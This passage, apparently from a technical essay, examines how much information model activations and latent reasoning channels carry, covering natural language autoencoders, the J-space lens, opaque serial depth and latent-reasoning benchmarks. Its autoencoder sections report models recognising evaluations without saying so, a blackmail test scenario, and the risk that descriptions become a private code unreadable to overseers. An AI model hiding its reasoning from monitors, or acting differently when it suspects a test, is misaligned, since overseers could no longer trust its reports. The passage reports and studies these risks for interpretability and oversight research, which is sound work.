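Information in a vector may have no effect on what the model writes, even when it is easy to read. Badger built a system in which one network turned passages into vectors that held nearly all of the text. A second network had to copy each passage from its vectors, and was shown the correct earlier tokens at each step. After training only to predict the next token, the second network copied 42.6% of tokens correctly, about as many as it could predict in ordinary text. After training on copying as well, it reached 82.7%. The first network stayed the same, so the second had not been using information that the vectors already held.

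To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change the activation and observe the output. Suppose a probe has found a direction that distinguishes singular from plural subjects, and the model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", and save both sets of vectors.
2. Run the first prompt again, but replace the part of its vector along the probe's direction with the value from the second prompt.
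3. Compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" with those from the unchanged run.
4. Make a change of the same size in a random direction as a control.

If "is" becomes more likely than "are" in the third step but not in the fourth, the model's choice of verb depends on that part of the vector. Replacing the whole vector would give weaker evidence, because the two vectors may differ in other ways that affect the verb.

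A failed test is harder to interpret. The model may take the subject's number from another direction, or from a copy in the KV cache that the test left untouched. The probe may also have found something that only correlates with the number in the training sentences. A positive result can also mislead, because the edited vector may be unlike any the model produces on its own.

Morris and colleagues also found that adding noise to embeddings harmed text reconstruction much more than search. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry reduced the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value but lowered search performance by only about 2%. Recovering the exact wording depended on fine differences between vectors that the search engine hardly needed. For language models, *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* leaves open how the recoverable information relates to the directions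 used for prediction.

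## Describing a vector in words and checking what is lost

A natural language autoencoder describes a vector in words, then rebuilds the vector from that description. The distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one shows how much the description left out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models.

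### From a vector to text and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. The target model supplies the activations and stays frozen. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes text about the activation. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from, reads that text and outputs a vector.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received such a vector as input. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and lists the features that a model would probably use to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to turn the lists back into activations. After the warm start, training no longer uses Claude's lists, and each step goes like this:

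1. Save an activation h from the target model.
2. Let the verbalizer write a description, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities.
3. Let the reconstructor turn the description into a vector ĥ.
4. Calculate the squared distance between h and ĥ.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to make this distance smaller, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that led to small distances.

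A penalty in the fifth step discourages the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared distance from h to ĥ) / (mean squared distance from h to the average activation).

If activations have a mean squared distance of 0.8 from their average and the reconstructions have a mean squared error of 0.2, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before calculating the FVE, so it doesn't measure errors in length.

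The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors. *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the download page for a verbalizer trained on Qwen2.5-7B, lists an FVE of 0.752 on the training data.

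### Converting FVE into bits

Shannon's theory also covers descriptions that are only approximately right. Suppose a number follows a bell curve with variance σ², and its description may be off by a mean squared error of D. The description then needs at least ½ log2(σ²/D) bits on average. The unexplained share of the variance, D/σ², is 1 − FVE, so the minimum is

½ log2(1/(1 − FVE)) bits per number.

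An FVE of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, which gives ½ log2 4 = 1 bit per number. The last column of the table applies the formula to a vector of 3,584 numbers, the length of Qwen2.5-7B's vectors, as if all the numbers varied equally and independently.

| FVE | Example | Bits per number | Bits for 3,584 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | Gemma-3-27B after the warm start | 0.34 | 1,236 |
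| 0.71 | Gemma-3-27B after training | 0.89 | 3,200 |
| 0.75 | Qwen2.5-7B after training | 1.00 | 3,584 |
| 0.99 | a nearly perfect reconstruction | 3.32 | 11,906 |

A readable description can't carry 3,584 bits. At 3 to 4 bits per token, a 300-token description carries about 1,000 bits, less than a third of that. Some of those bits reflect only the verbalizer's random choice among several possible wordings.

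The mismatch doesn't depend on how predictable the text is. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), an independent test on Qwen2.5-7B, reported an FVE of 0.70 with descriptions of at most 150 tokens. Even if every token carried its maximum of 17.2 bits, 150 tokens would carry only 2,580 bits, less than the 3,113 the formula requires for that FVE. This limit applies to any code, even an unreadable one, so the numbers in these vectors can't all follow independent bell curves of equal width, which the formula assumes.

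Suppose instead that 500 directions account for 90% of the variance and the other 3,084 directions share the remaining 10%. The most efficient description with an FVE of 0.75 ignores the weak directions, which leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, and allows error equal to another 15% of the variance in the strong ones. Each strong direction then has six times as much variance as error and needs ½ log2 6 = 1.29 bits. The total is 646 bits, which a readable text of 300 tokens could hold.

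In the same example, reaching an FVE of 0.99 would take about 7,790 bits, because the description would have to cover the weak directions as well. Reaching 0.75 would take only a twelfth of those bits, so an FVE of 0.75 doesn't mean the description contains 75% of the vector's information.

Vectors may also form clusters. If there are a million equally common clusters, and the differences between them make up 75% of the variance, naming a vector's cluster takes 20 bits and gives an FVE of 0.75. Knowing the last token the model has read seems to help in a similar way. Descriptions usually end with a paragraph about this token. *Some observations about NLA explanations* found that, for Gemma 3 12B, deleting this paragraph damaged the reconstruction far more than deleting the other two together. Vectors at whole words were also easier to rebuild than vectors at spaces and punctuation, which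 occur in every kind of text.

In the independent test on Qwen2.5-7B, an autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraphs of descriptions reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the 0.70 reached with full descriptions. The final paragraphs name the last token, which takes at most 17.2 bits, but they also cover what might come next, so the token alone probably explains less than 67% of the variance. Still, much of a high FVE can come from the last token, which anyone with the prompt already knows.

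The descriptions are as long as they are partly because training gives the verbalizer little reward for brevity, so their length also doesn't show that one vector carries as much information as 500 tokens. In an informal experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small deduction from the verbalizer's reward for every token made descriptions 28% shorter with almost no change in FVE. A larger deduction made them about 40% shorter and lowered the FVE by only 0.015.

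### Invented details

When Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a rhyme about a man grabbing a carrot, one description of an internal vector quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Such inventions are common. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's finding that, for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, the input text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about people or other named things, and 24% of claims about details.

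Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while FVE rose. They also deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the topic worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were noisy, so the reconstruction error can't reliably show whether a particular claim is true.

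A false claim in a description can still help the reconstructor. For a text about Korean royal records, one description named a historical source that the text never mentions, but the name indicated the right country, period and kind of document. The text that Zhao, He and colleagues recovered from single vectors contained the same kind of error.

Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for repeated themes. However, they could check only claims about the input. A claim such as "the model suspects it is being tested" can't be checked against the input text, and the verbalizer might have produced it from the topic alone.

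Researchers tested this kind of claim by checking whether the descriptions change when they should. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response if the description of any token's activation mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of responses counted on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Adding a vector associated with being tested made such descriptions more common, and subtracting it made them rarer. The activations therefore seem to hold information about testing that doesn't appear in the written responses.

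The descriptions can also miss information. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6's written output mentioned a suspected test more often than the descriptions did. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion left it out. The vectors at those tokens may not have contained the suspicion, or the verbalizer may have described other information instead.

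### Text as a private code

Training on reconstruction error rewards any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the vector, so the two networks could develop a private code in which English words no longer have their usual meaning. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while FVE increased.

To look for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited finished descriptions without changing their meaning, by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow over training. If the descriptions had relied on a code based on exact words or their order, FVE would have fallen much more. Shortening descriptions to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, but this also removed content.

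A code made of false statements would survive paraphrasing. In the independent test on Qwen2.5-7B, Claude wrote false lists for the warm start in an attempt to produce such a code. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each claim in the finished descriptions.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
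| Deliberately false lists | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false warm start rebuilt the vectors almost as well, although nearly all its claims were wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* offers two explanations. The false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, which may be enough for a decent reconstruction. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to decode. Translating the descriptions into French would preserve both kinds of information.

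With the normal warm start, the share of plausible claims in the descriptions fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose from 0.61 to 0.70. The test used a small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Its descriptions were much less accurate than those for Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.6's autoencoder had a lower FVE of 0.61, so FVE is a poor guide to whether a description is true.

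The reinforcement learning removed useless text. When every warm-start list ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. That sentence was the same for every vector, so it took up tokens without helping the reconstructor.

### Editing the description

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should make it possible to change the model's output in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the carrot rhyme. Opus 4.6 normally ends its second line with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. The test had four steps:

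1. Replace every mention of the rabbit and its rhymes with "mouse", "house" and "cheese".
2. Let the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited description into vectors.
3. Subtract the first vector from the second.
4. Add the difference, scaled to a chosen strength, to the model's activation at the end of the first line.

At high enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

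The test uses only the difference between two reconstructions, so any error they share cancels out. This means it can work even if the description leaves out most of the vector. A stricter test replaces the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This replacement changed the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, where the autoencoder read the layer that earlier research had linked to planning rhymes. It didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, which may plan the rhyme at another layer or spread the plan over several tokens.

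In the rhyme test, the added vector might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers much more common. A random vector had less effect. The original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

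### The part of a vector that stands for words

FVE weights each direction by its variance, so a reconstruction can reach an FVE of 0.99 while leaving out a direction with 1% of the variance, even if that direction decides whether the model answers yes or no. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a small part of Claude's activations that has a similarly outsized effect.

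They looked for directions that make a model more likely to produce a certain word, now or later. To find them, they changed activations at one layer very slightly and calculated how the final layer's vectors would respond, at the same position and at all later ones. Averaging these responses over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer. Multiplying an activation h by J, and then by W, the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores, gives a ranking of words:

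lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this "Jacobian lens" shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The lens assigns one direction to each token in the vocabulary. To measure how much of an activation these directions explain, Gurnee and colleagues approximated the activation as a sum of a few directions with positive weights, usually no more than 25. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. Beyond about 25 directions, adding another lens direction improved the approximation no more than adding a random one. The part of an activation in the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the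 activation's variance.

The formula for counting sparse features gives a rough ceiling for this part. Picking 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, in no particular order, takes 332 bits. Recording the strength of each token at 7 bits adds 175, for a total of 507 bits, or 31 times the ceiling for one token. The real figure should be much lower because the active words are often related. When the model read "shark", "whale", "fish" and "ocean" were also active. When it read a list of unrelated words, at any comma only about six of them were active across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

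To test whether this small part matters, Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a J-space part, which held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They tried to replace its choice using one part of the vectors at a time, with changes of equal size.

| Test | J-space part | Remainder |
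|---|---|---|
| Replacement becomes one of the model's five likeliest answers | 59% | 5% |
| Answer to a two-step question changes to match the replacement | 61% | 28% |

In two-step questions like the one about the spider, the J-space part held 10 to 15% of the variance. When the researchers kept the J-space part from changing, the remainder's effect fell from 28% to 6%, so most of that effect had passed through the J-space in later layers.

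When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across enough layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero. Its performance on multiple-choice exam questions and sentiment judgements was almost unaffected. On mathematical word problems, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They suggest that the written steps held information the model would otherwise have had to keep in its vectors.

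The model also uses the rest of the activation. When it continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at roughly the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear in the lens, and changing them changed its answer. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed which famous author the model named in response to a Spanish passage, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. A model can therefore use one form of the same information for routine prediction and another for reporting or reasoning.

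The share of a vector that words can express depends heavily on the method for turning the words back into numbers. The J-space and an autoencoder's description both use words, but the J-space explains at most 10% of the variance, while the description explains 60 to 80%. The autoencoder's reconstructor is a large network that can infer from "a comma in a legal contract" what else such vectors usually contain, whereas the J-space part is only a sum of fixed directions. The two studies also calculate explained variance differently.

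### Criticism of the workspace study

Readers discussing *A global workspace in language models* on the forum LessWrong objected to the name "J-space" because it suggests a fixed set of dimensions within the vector. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there are more lens directions than dimensions, so the directions may span the entire space. The small share of variance therefore depends on allowing only a few directions at a time. The lens also misses concepts that have no single token. For example, "prompt injection" appears as two words, and the lens doesn't show that they belong together.

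The comparison with a global workspace comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* calls the J-space "an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". This objection doesn't affect the measurements of variance or the replacement tests, which would give the same results under any theory of consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

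Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the scientists who developed the theory, wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* after several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose team revised its report partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model. The percentages in the replacement tests come from Anthropic's experiments on its Claude models, whose weights are not public.

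## Finding out whether a wider channel between steps helps

A vector can carry far more information than a token without improving a model's answers. To test whether the extra capacity helps, researchers widen the channel between steps and compare the results. They first have to identify the channel, because a model that reasons in text already passes a lot of data from each position to later ones.

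### A million bits per position

Later positions read the results of earlier ones from the KV cache. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 32 layers stores a key vector and a value vector for every position. Each of these vectors has 1,024 numbers at 16 bits, so one position takes up

32 × 2 × 1,024 × 16 = 1,048,576 bits.

The storage ceiling for what a position already passes on is 16 times that of the model's final vector and about 62,000 times the 17-bit ceiling for a token. If the benefit depended on total storage, feeding back the final vector would hardly help, because its 65,536 bits would add only 6%.

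What matters is which layers can read the data. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call the results in the cache "depth-frozen". Each layer reads only its own keys and values, which the model computed from the output of the layer below. At position t, layer ℓ can therefore draw on

{(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t, ℓ′ < ℓ},

the outputs of lower layers at earlier positions. Layer 1 sees the earlier positions only as token embeddings. The output of layer 32 never enters the cache, and it affects later positions only through the choice of a token.

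Suppose a calculation needs one layer for each step, and a 32-layer model has finished 20 steps by layer 20 at some position. The next position can read the result from the cache at layer 21, but it then has only 12 layers left, the same as the first position. If the model writes the result as a token, the next position can use it from layer 1, with all 32 layers left. A million bits in the cache can't replace the token's 17 bits here, because the next position can't read the result from the cache until layer 21.

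Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe an error by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told the model that Fred had taken out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. It gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then said that Fred was very likely to find a cash machine there. Research on a smaller model, Gemma2-9B, suggests why. Its early layers represented "bank" ambiguously, and only later layers represented it as a river bank. The early layers at later positions have no access to what the later layers computed, so they start again from the ambiguous word. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

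A transformer needs only about log n layers to track some simple kinds of state over n tokens, because it can combine many updates at once. Mozer and colleagues point out that this proves only that suitable weights exist, and that training may not find them.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a measure of this limit in 2026. The opaque serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through something a person could read, such as a written token. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has worked out a version with precise rules. For a standard transformer, it gives the depth as roughly

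layers × (4 × log2 d + log2 n + 17),

where d is the length of the vectors, n is the length of the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. The logarithms appear because each operation combines only two numbers, so adding up 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds of pairwise addition.

For Llama-3.1-8B with its maximum text length of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 32 × (4 × 12 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. Reasoning in text for longer doesn't increase this depth, because every written token ends the chain. With latent reasoning, the depth of one pass is multiplied by the number of latent steps, so six steps would give 15,744 and a thousand would give 2.6 million. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, so the six-step systems in most experiments are still no deeper than some ordinary models.

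Opaque serial depth counts operations rather than bits, so a model that passed a single unreadable number from step to step would have about the same opaque serial depth as one that passed thousands. Replacing tokens with vectors one for one doesn't change the total depth, because each step still goes through every layer, but the model no longer has to put its intermediate results into words.

### The case for vectors and the case for tokens

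*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives a reason to expect that models that pass vectors between steps will eventually outperform models that reason in text. A model that passes vectors can do everything a text-reasoning model can, because it can pass the embedding of the token it would have written. It can also pass a richer vector when that helps. The best possible vector-passing model is therefore at least as good as the best possible text-reasoning model.

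Training may not find the best possible model, though. The essay points out that training text is full of reasoning in words, while no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors exists. A model therefore starts out better prepared to reason in words than in vectors.

Passing vectors between steps also slows training. In ordinary training, the text supplies the token at every position, so the model can process a document of 8,192 tokens in one pass. If the input at each position includes the vector from the previous position, an exact calculation takes 8,192 sequential passes.

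Another argument for tokens is that they remove noise. Each relay on an analogue telephone line amplifies noise along with the voice, whereas a digital relay identifies each symbol and sends out a clean copy. Choosing a token similarly removes any error in the model's final vector that is too small to change the choice. A larger error produces a wrong word, but the model can read that word later and correct it. If the model passes on a vector of several thousand numbers instead, and the vector is slightly off, nothing marks which part is wrong.

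How much small errors build up depends on whether each step shrinks or enlarges the earlier ones. Suppose every step adds a random error of 1% of the vector's length. If steps leave old errors unchanged, the total grows with the square root of the number of steps, to 10% after 100 steps and 32% after 1,000. If each step shrinks old errors by 10%, the total never exceeds about 2.3%. But if each step enlarges them by 1%, an early error grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps. The noise argument therefore assumes that training doesn't teach the model to shrink its errors.

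### Replacing written steps with vectors

Coconut, an early test, feeds a model's final vectors back in place of words. Later researchers have used it as a baseline, along with CODI, which Zhenyi Shen and colleagues published in 2025. CODI trains one model to reason both in words and in six vectors, and to reach a similar internal state either way just before the answer.

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, compared both with a method of their own, Latent-SFT. They suspected that raw final vectors work badly as inputs because they look nothing like the token embeddings that the first layer normally receives. Latent-SFT therefore turns the final vector into probabilities α_i for all the tokens and feeds back the weighted average of their embeddings e_i:

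z = Σ α_i e_i.

If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "16" a probability of 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "8" plus 0.4 times that of "16". The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, a set of elementary word problems.

| Method | Average steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 70.1 tokens | 49.4% |
| Coconut | 6 vectors | 23.1% |
| CODI | 6 vectors | 13.3% |
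| Latent-SFT with raw final vectors | 12.8 vectors | 41.1% |
| Latent-SFT with averaged embeddings | 12.8 vectors | 52.4% |
| Latent-SFT with averaged embeddings, shorter chains | 6.8 vectors | 46.8% |

Averaged embeddings beat raw vectors by 11 points with the same number of steps. Both kinds of vector have the same number of dimensions, so the format can't explain the difference. The result supports the argument from language habits, since the vectors that resembled ordinary input worked better.

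Latent-SFT also did better than written reasoning, using less than a fifth as many steps. On the larger Llama-3.2-3B, its lead shrank to 1.3 points (62.4% against 61.1%).

Deng and colleagues tested harder problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Latent-SFT scored 79.8% with an average of 759 steps, while written reasoning scored 73.8% with 2,766. On AIME 2024, Latent-SFT scored 19.2% with 1,484 steps, and written reasoning scored 17.7% with 4,016.

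These comparisons put written reasoning at a disadvantage, because every chain was limited to about 4,000 steps. The average written chain on AIME was about that long, so most probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. The results show that latent steps save space, but not that a model reasons better in vectors when the text can be as long as it needs to be.

### How much text one latent step covers

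Deng and colleagues also measured how many written tokens each latent step stands for. They took the probabilities that a latent step gives to all tokens and checked which tokens of the corresponding written chain were among the K most likely. A score above 1 means one step covers more than one written token on average. Nearly all GSM8K problems scored above 1, and models trained to compress twice as much scored nearly twice as high.

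The score is a generous measure of information. In one version of the test, K was 300. If a written token is among 300 equally likely candidates, a reader still needs log2 300 = 8.2 bits to identify it, about half the 17 bits needed without the list. The list also doesn't give the order of the tokens. A score of 2 therefore doesn't mean the next step could recover two words from the vector.

In another test, the latent steps supported an average of three or four different solutions to the same problem. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model follows several lines of reasoning at once. But different solutions often share numbers, so the same few likely tokens may count as support for more than one solution.

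### What CODI's vectors contain

The low score for CODI in the table comes from another group's attempt to reproduce it. A team of interpretability researchers trained CODI on the same Llama model and got 41.6% on GSM8K with six latent steps, three times the score in the table. Scores for latent methods evidently depend heavily on how the models are trained, so a single poor result is weak evidence against a method.

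The team's model reached 42.1% when it wrote out its reasoning and 36.7% when it answered immediately. Since all three scores come from the same weights, the six vectors contributed only about 5 points. Most of the model's ability came from other sources, including its training on written solutions.

The researchers then tried to decode the vectors from three-step problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then each member recruits 2 others. The intermediate results are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the answer is 8 + 16 = 24. When the researchers converted the latent vectors into token scores, the third vector strongly indicated "8" and the fifth "16". Most of the other vectors gave no clear result.

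To check whether the model used these numbers, they replaced the vectors with averages of vectors from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if the other problems had the same intermediate result, but dropped if they had a different one. Replacing the fifth vector this way sometimes changed the answer to the one the new number implied, far more often than replacing it with a random vector did.

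Finally, they removed the specific numbers from the model's representation of the question, which reduced its accuracy from 55% to almost zero. Restoring the latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%. Averaged vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked as well as the originals, so anything else the originals contained made little difference.

This allows a rough estimate of how much information the model used. The numbers in the problems ranged from 1 to 10. In the example about the team, the first intermediate result must lie between 2 and 20, which takes at most 4.2 bits, and the second between 2 and 200, which takes at most 7.6 bits. Each vector has room for 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits, but a single written token could have carried either number. For this small model and these simple problems, the wider channel delivered about as much information as written tokens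 would have.

### Codes with 13 bits per step

If discrete symbols help by removing noise, short codes might do better than vectors even when the codes mean nothing to people. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* with a method called Discrete Latent Reasoning. They turned written solutions into images, compressed the images into vectors, and sorted the vectors into 10,000 clusters. Each cluster became a new entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then learned to reason by writing these codes, which carry at most log2 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits each.

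These are their results for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. They took the scores for the older methods from earlier papers.

| Method | Average steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 119.8 tokens | 83.1% |
| No reasoning | 0 | 27.4% |
| Coconut | 6 vectors | 16.9% |
| CODI | 6 vectors | 7.3% |
| CoLaR, another method with vectors | 39.6 vectors | 40.0% |
| Codes, before reinforcement learning | 6.4 codes | 47.4% |
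| Codes, after reinforcement learning | 6.5 codes | 62.2% |

The six vectors in Coconut have room for 6 × 2,560 × 16 = 245,760 bits, while 6.5 codes have room for about 86. Yet the codes did much better, even before the reinforcement learning that the older methods didn't have. Accuracy rose when Chang and colleagues increased the number of available codes from 2,500 to 10,000, but it didn't rise further with 40,000, which let each step carry two more bits.

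These results fit the noise argument but don't prove it. Codes also let the model train as usual, by predicting the next symbol, and they came with a target for every step. Any of these differences could account for the higher scores.

Coconut scored 10 points lower than a model trained to answer at once, which counts against the argument that a wider channel must help. Coconut could have matched that model by ignoring its vectors, but training did not find that solution.

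Written reasoning still did much better than the codes. But it used 18 times as many steps, and each step gives the model another pass through all its layers, so the gap may come from the extra computation as much as from the words. On MATH-500, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 69.4% with 311 written tokens and 54.0% with 30 codes. The 2-billion-parameter version did better with codes, scoring 34.0% compared with 29.2% for text.

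The codes also show that a narrow channel can be unreadable. Redwood Research counts a step as readable only if the model learned its symbols from material that people can understand. The new codes don't meet this standard, although each carries fewer bits than a word.

### Adding a vector to the token

Full-bandwidth transformers keep the token and pass the final vector along with it. At each step, Wang and colleagues combine the token's embedding e with the previous final vector h to form the next input:

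input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e).

W_H and W_G are matrices that the model learns, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The token controls how much of each number in the transformed vector is kept. This adds less than 1% to the computation in a normal step.

To keep training fast, Wang and colleagues approximate the step-by-step calculation. They first run the model on the whole text in the normal way, then shift all the final vectors one position to the right, combine them with the tokens there, and run the model on the whole text again. Three such passes are enough for the vectors to settle. They add the extra passes only in the last quarter of training, so total compute rises by 28 or 50%, depending on the schedule. This answers much of the objection about slow training, at least for small models.

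Wang and colleagues' tests also bear on the noise argument. A model trained with at most two passes became unstable when run for more. When they replaced a few of the two-pass batches, 3% of all training, with three-pass batches, the model stayed stable for 30 passes, and a longer test found similar stability at 1,000. So errors build up in some models, but training can prevent this. The token at every position may have helped by giving the model a fixed reference, which Coconut's latent steps lack.

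The models have a billion parameters. Their vectors contain 1,536 numbers and have room for about 1,480 times as many bits as a token. Wang and colleagues describe their experiments, which use up to 400 billion tokens of text, as the largest pretraining runs in this line of research. The table gives scores after instruction tuning for the version that uses 50% more training compute. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming.

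| Test | Vector off | Vector on | Vector on, prompt read twice | Standard model, 400 billion tokens | Standard model, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |

The first two columns of scores give the clearest evidence because they come from the same weights and almost the same computation per token. Switching the vector on raised all four scores, and it raised 11 of 12 across the three versions that Wang and colleagues tuned this way. The individual differences are small (3.6 points on MATH-500 is 18 problems), but chance would rarely produce such a consistent pattern.

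A comparison with standard models has to allow for the extra training. The full-bandwidth model took as much computation to train as a standard model trained on 600 billion tokens, but the study did not include a standard model trained on that much text. If scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of the training text, such a model would reach about 69.2% on GSM8K, 46.8% on MATH-500, 47.1% on HumanEval and 41.0% on MBPP. The full-bandwidth model beats these estimates by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 2.2 on MATH-500 and less than half a point on MBPP, and falls 0.8 points short on HumanEval. When it reads the prompt a second time, it beats all four estimates by 1.3 to 3.9 points, but this takes some extra computation for every question.

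With roughly equal training compute, a channel about 1,480 times as wide raises scores by a point or two. Larger models might gain more, because they have more layers whose results can't otherwise return to the bottom layers, but no one has published a test of this method on a larger model.

Before instruction tuning, the models often wrote shorter solutions with the vector on, as one would expect if they no longer had to put some intermediate results into words. The effect weakened after instruction tuning on written examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that learning to imitate fully written solutions led the models to write out more of their steps again.

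### Better answers from less information

A wide channel can also carry information from outside the model. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that search the web over several steps. Search results can fill most of an agent's input. In the paper's system, Coca-Cola, a smaller model reads each result together with the task and compresses it into 128 vectors, which the agent receives instead of the text. Training rewards vectors that lead the agent to the same next action it would take after reading the full text.

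The agents used 70% to 89% fewer tokens and answered more questions correctly. With Qwen models, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 11.0% to 25.7% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. With GLM models, it rose from 41.5% to 51.5% on TriviaQA.

These gains can't come from extra information about the web pages, because the smaller model computed the vectors from text that the agent would otherwise have read in full. By the data processing inequality, processing that text can't add information about the pages. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material in the full text distracted the agents. Summaries in ordinary words brought part of the same benefit, raising the HotpotQA score to 23.1%.

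The number of vectors mattered less than their content. On NQ, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, answers were scored by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Eight vectors scored 26.3, about the same as the full text at 26.1, and using 128 vectors raised the score only to 31.5. When Liu and colleagues kept all 128 vectors but trained them to reproduce the search results instead of preserving the agent's next action, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 23.5% to 17.0%.

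### From accuracy back to bits

A better score shows that a channel carried useful information only if nothing else changed. In the full-bandwidth experiment, the same weights did better with the vector than without it, so the vector gave the lower layers something they couldn't get from the token and the cache. Most of the other comparisons also changed the training, the number of steps or the amount of computation.

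Even a clean gain gives only a minimum number of bits. Suppose a question has M equally likely answers, and the receiver knows nothing about it except what comes through the channel. If the receiver is right with probability a, Fano's inequality says that the channel carried at least

log2 M − H(a) − (1 − a) × log2(M − 1) bits,

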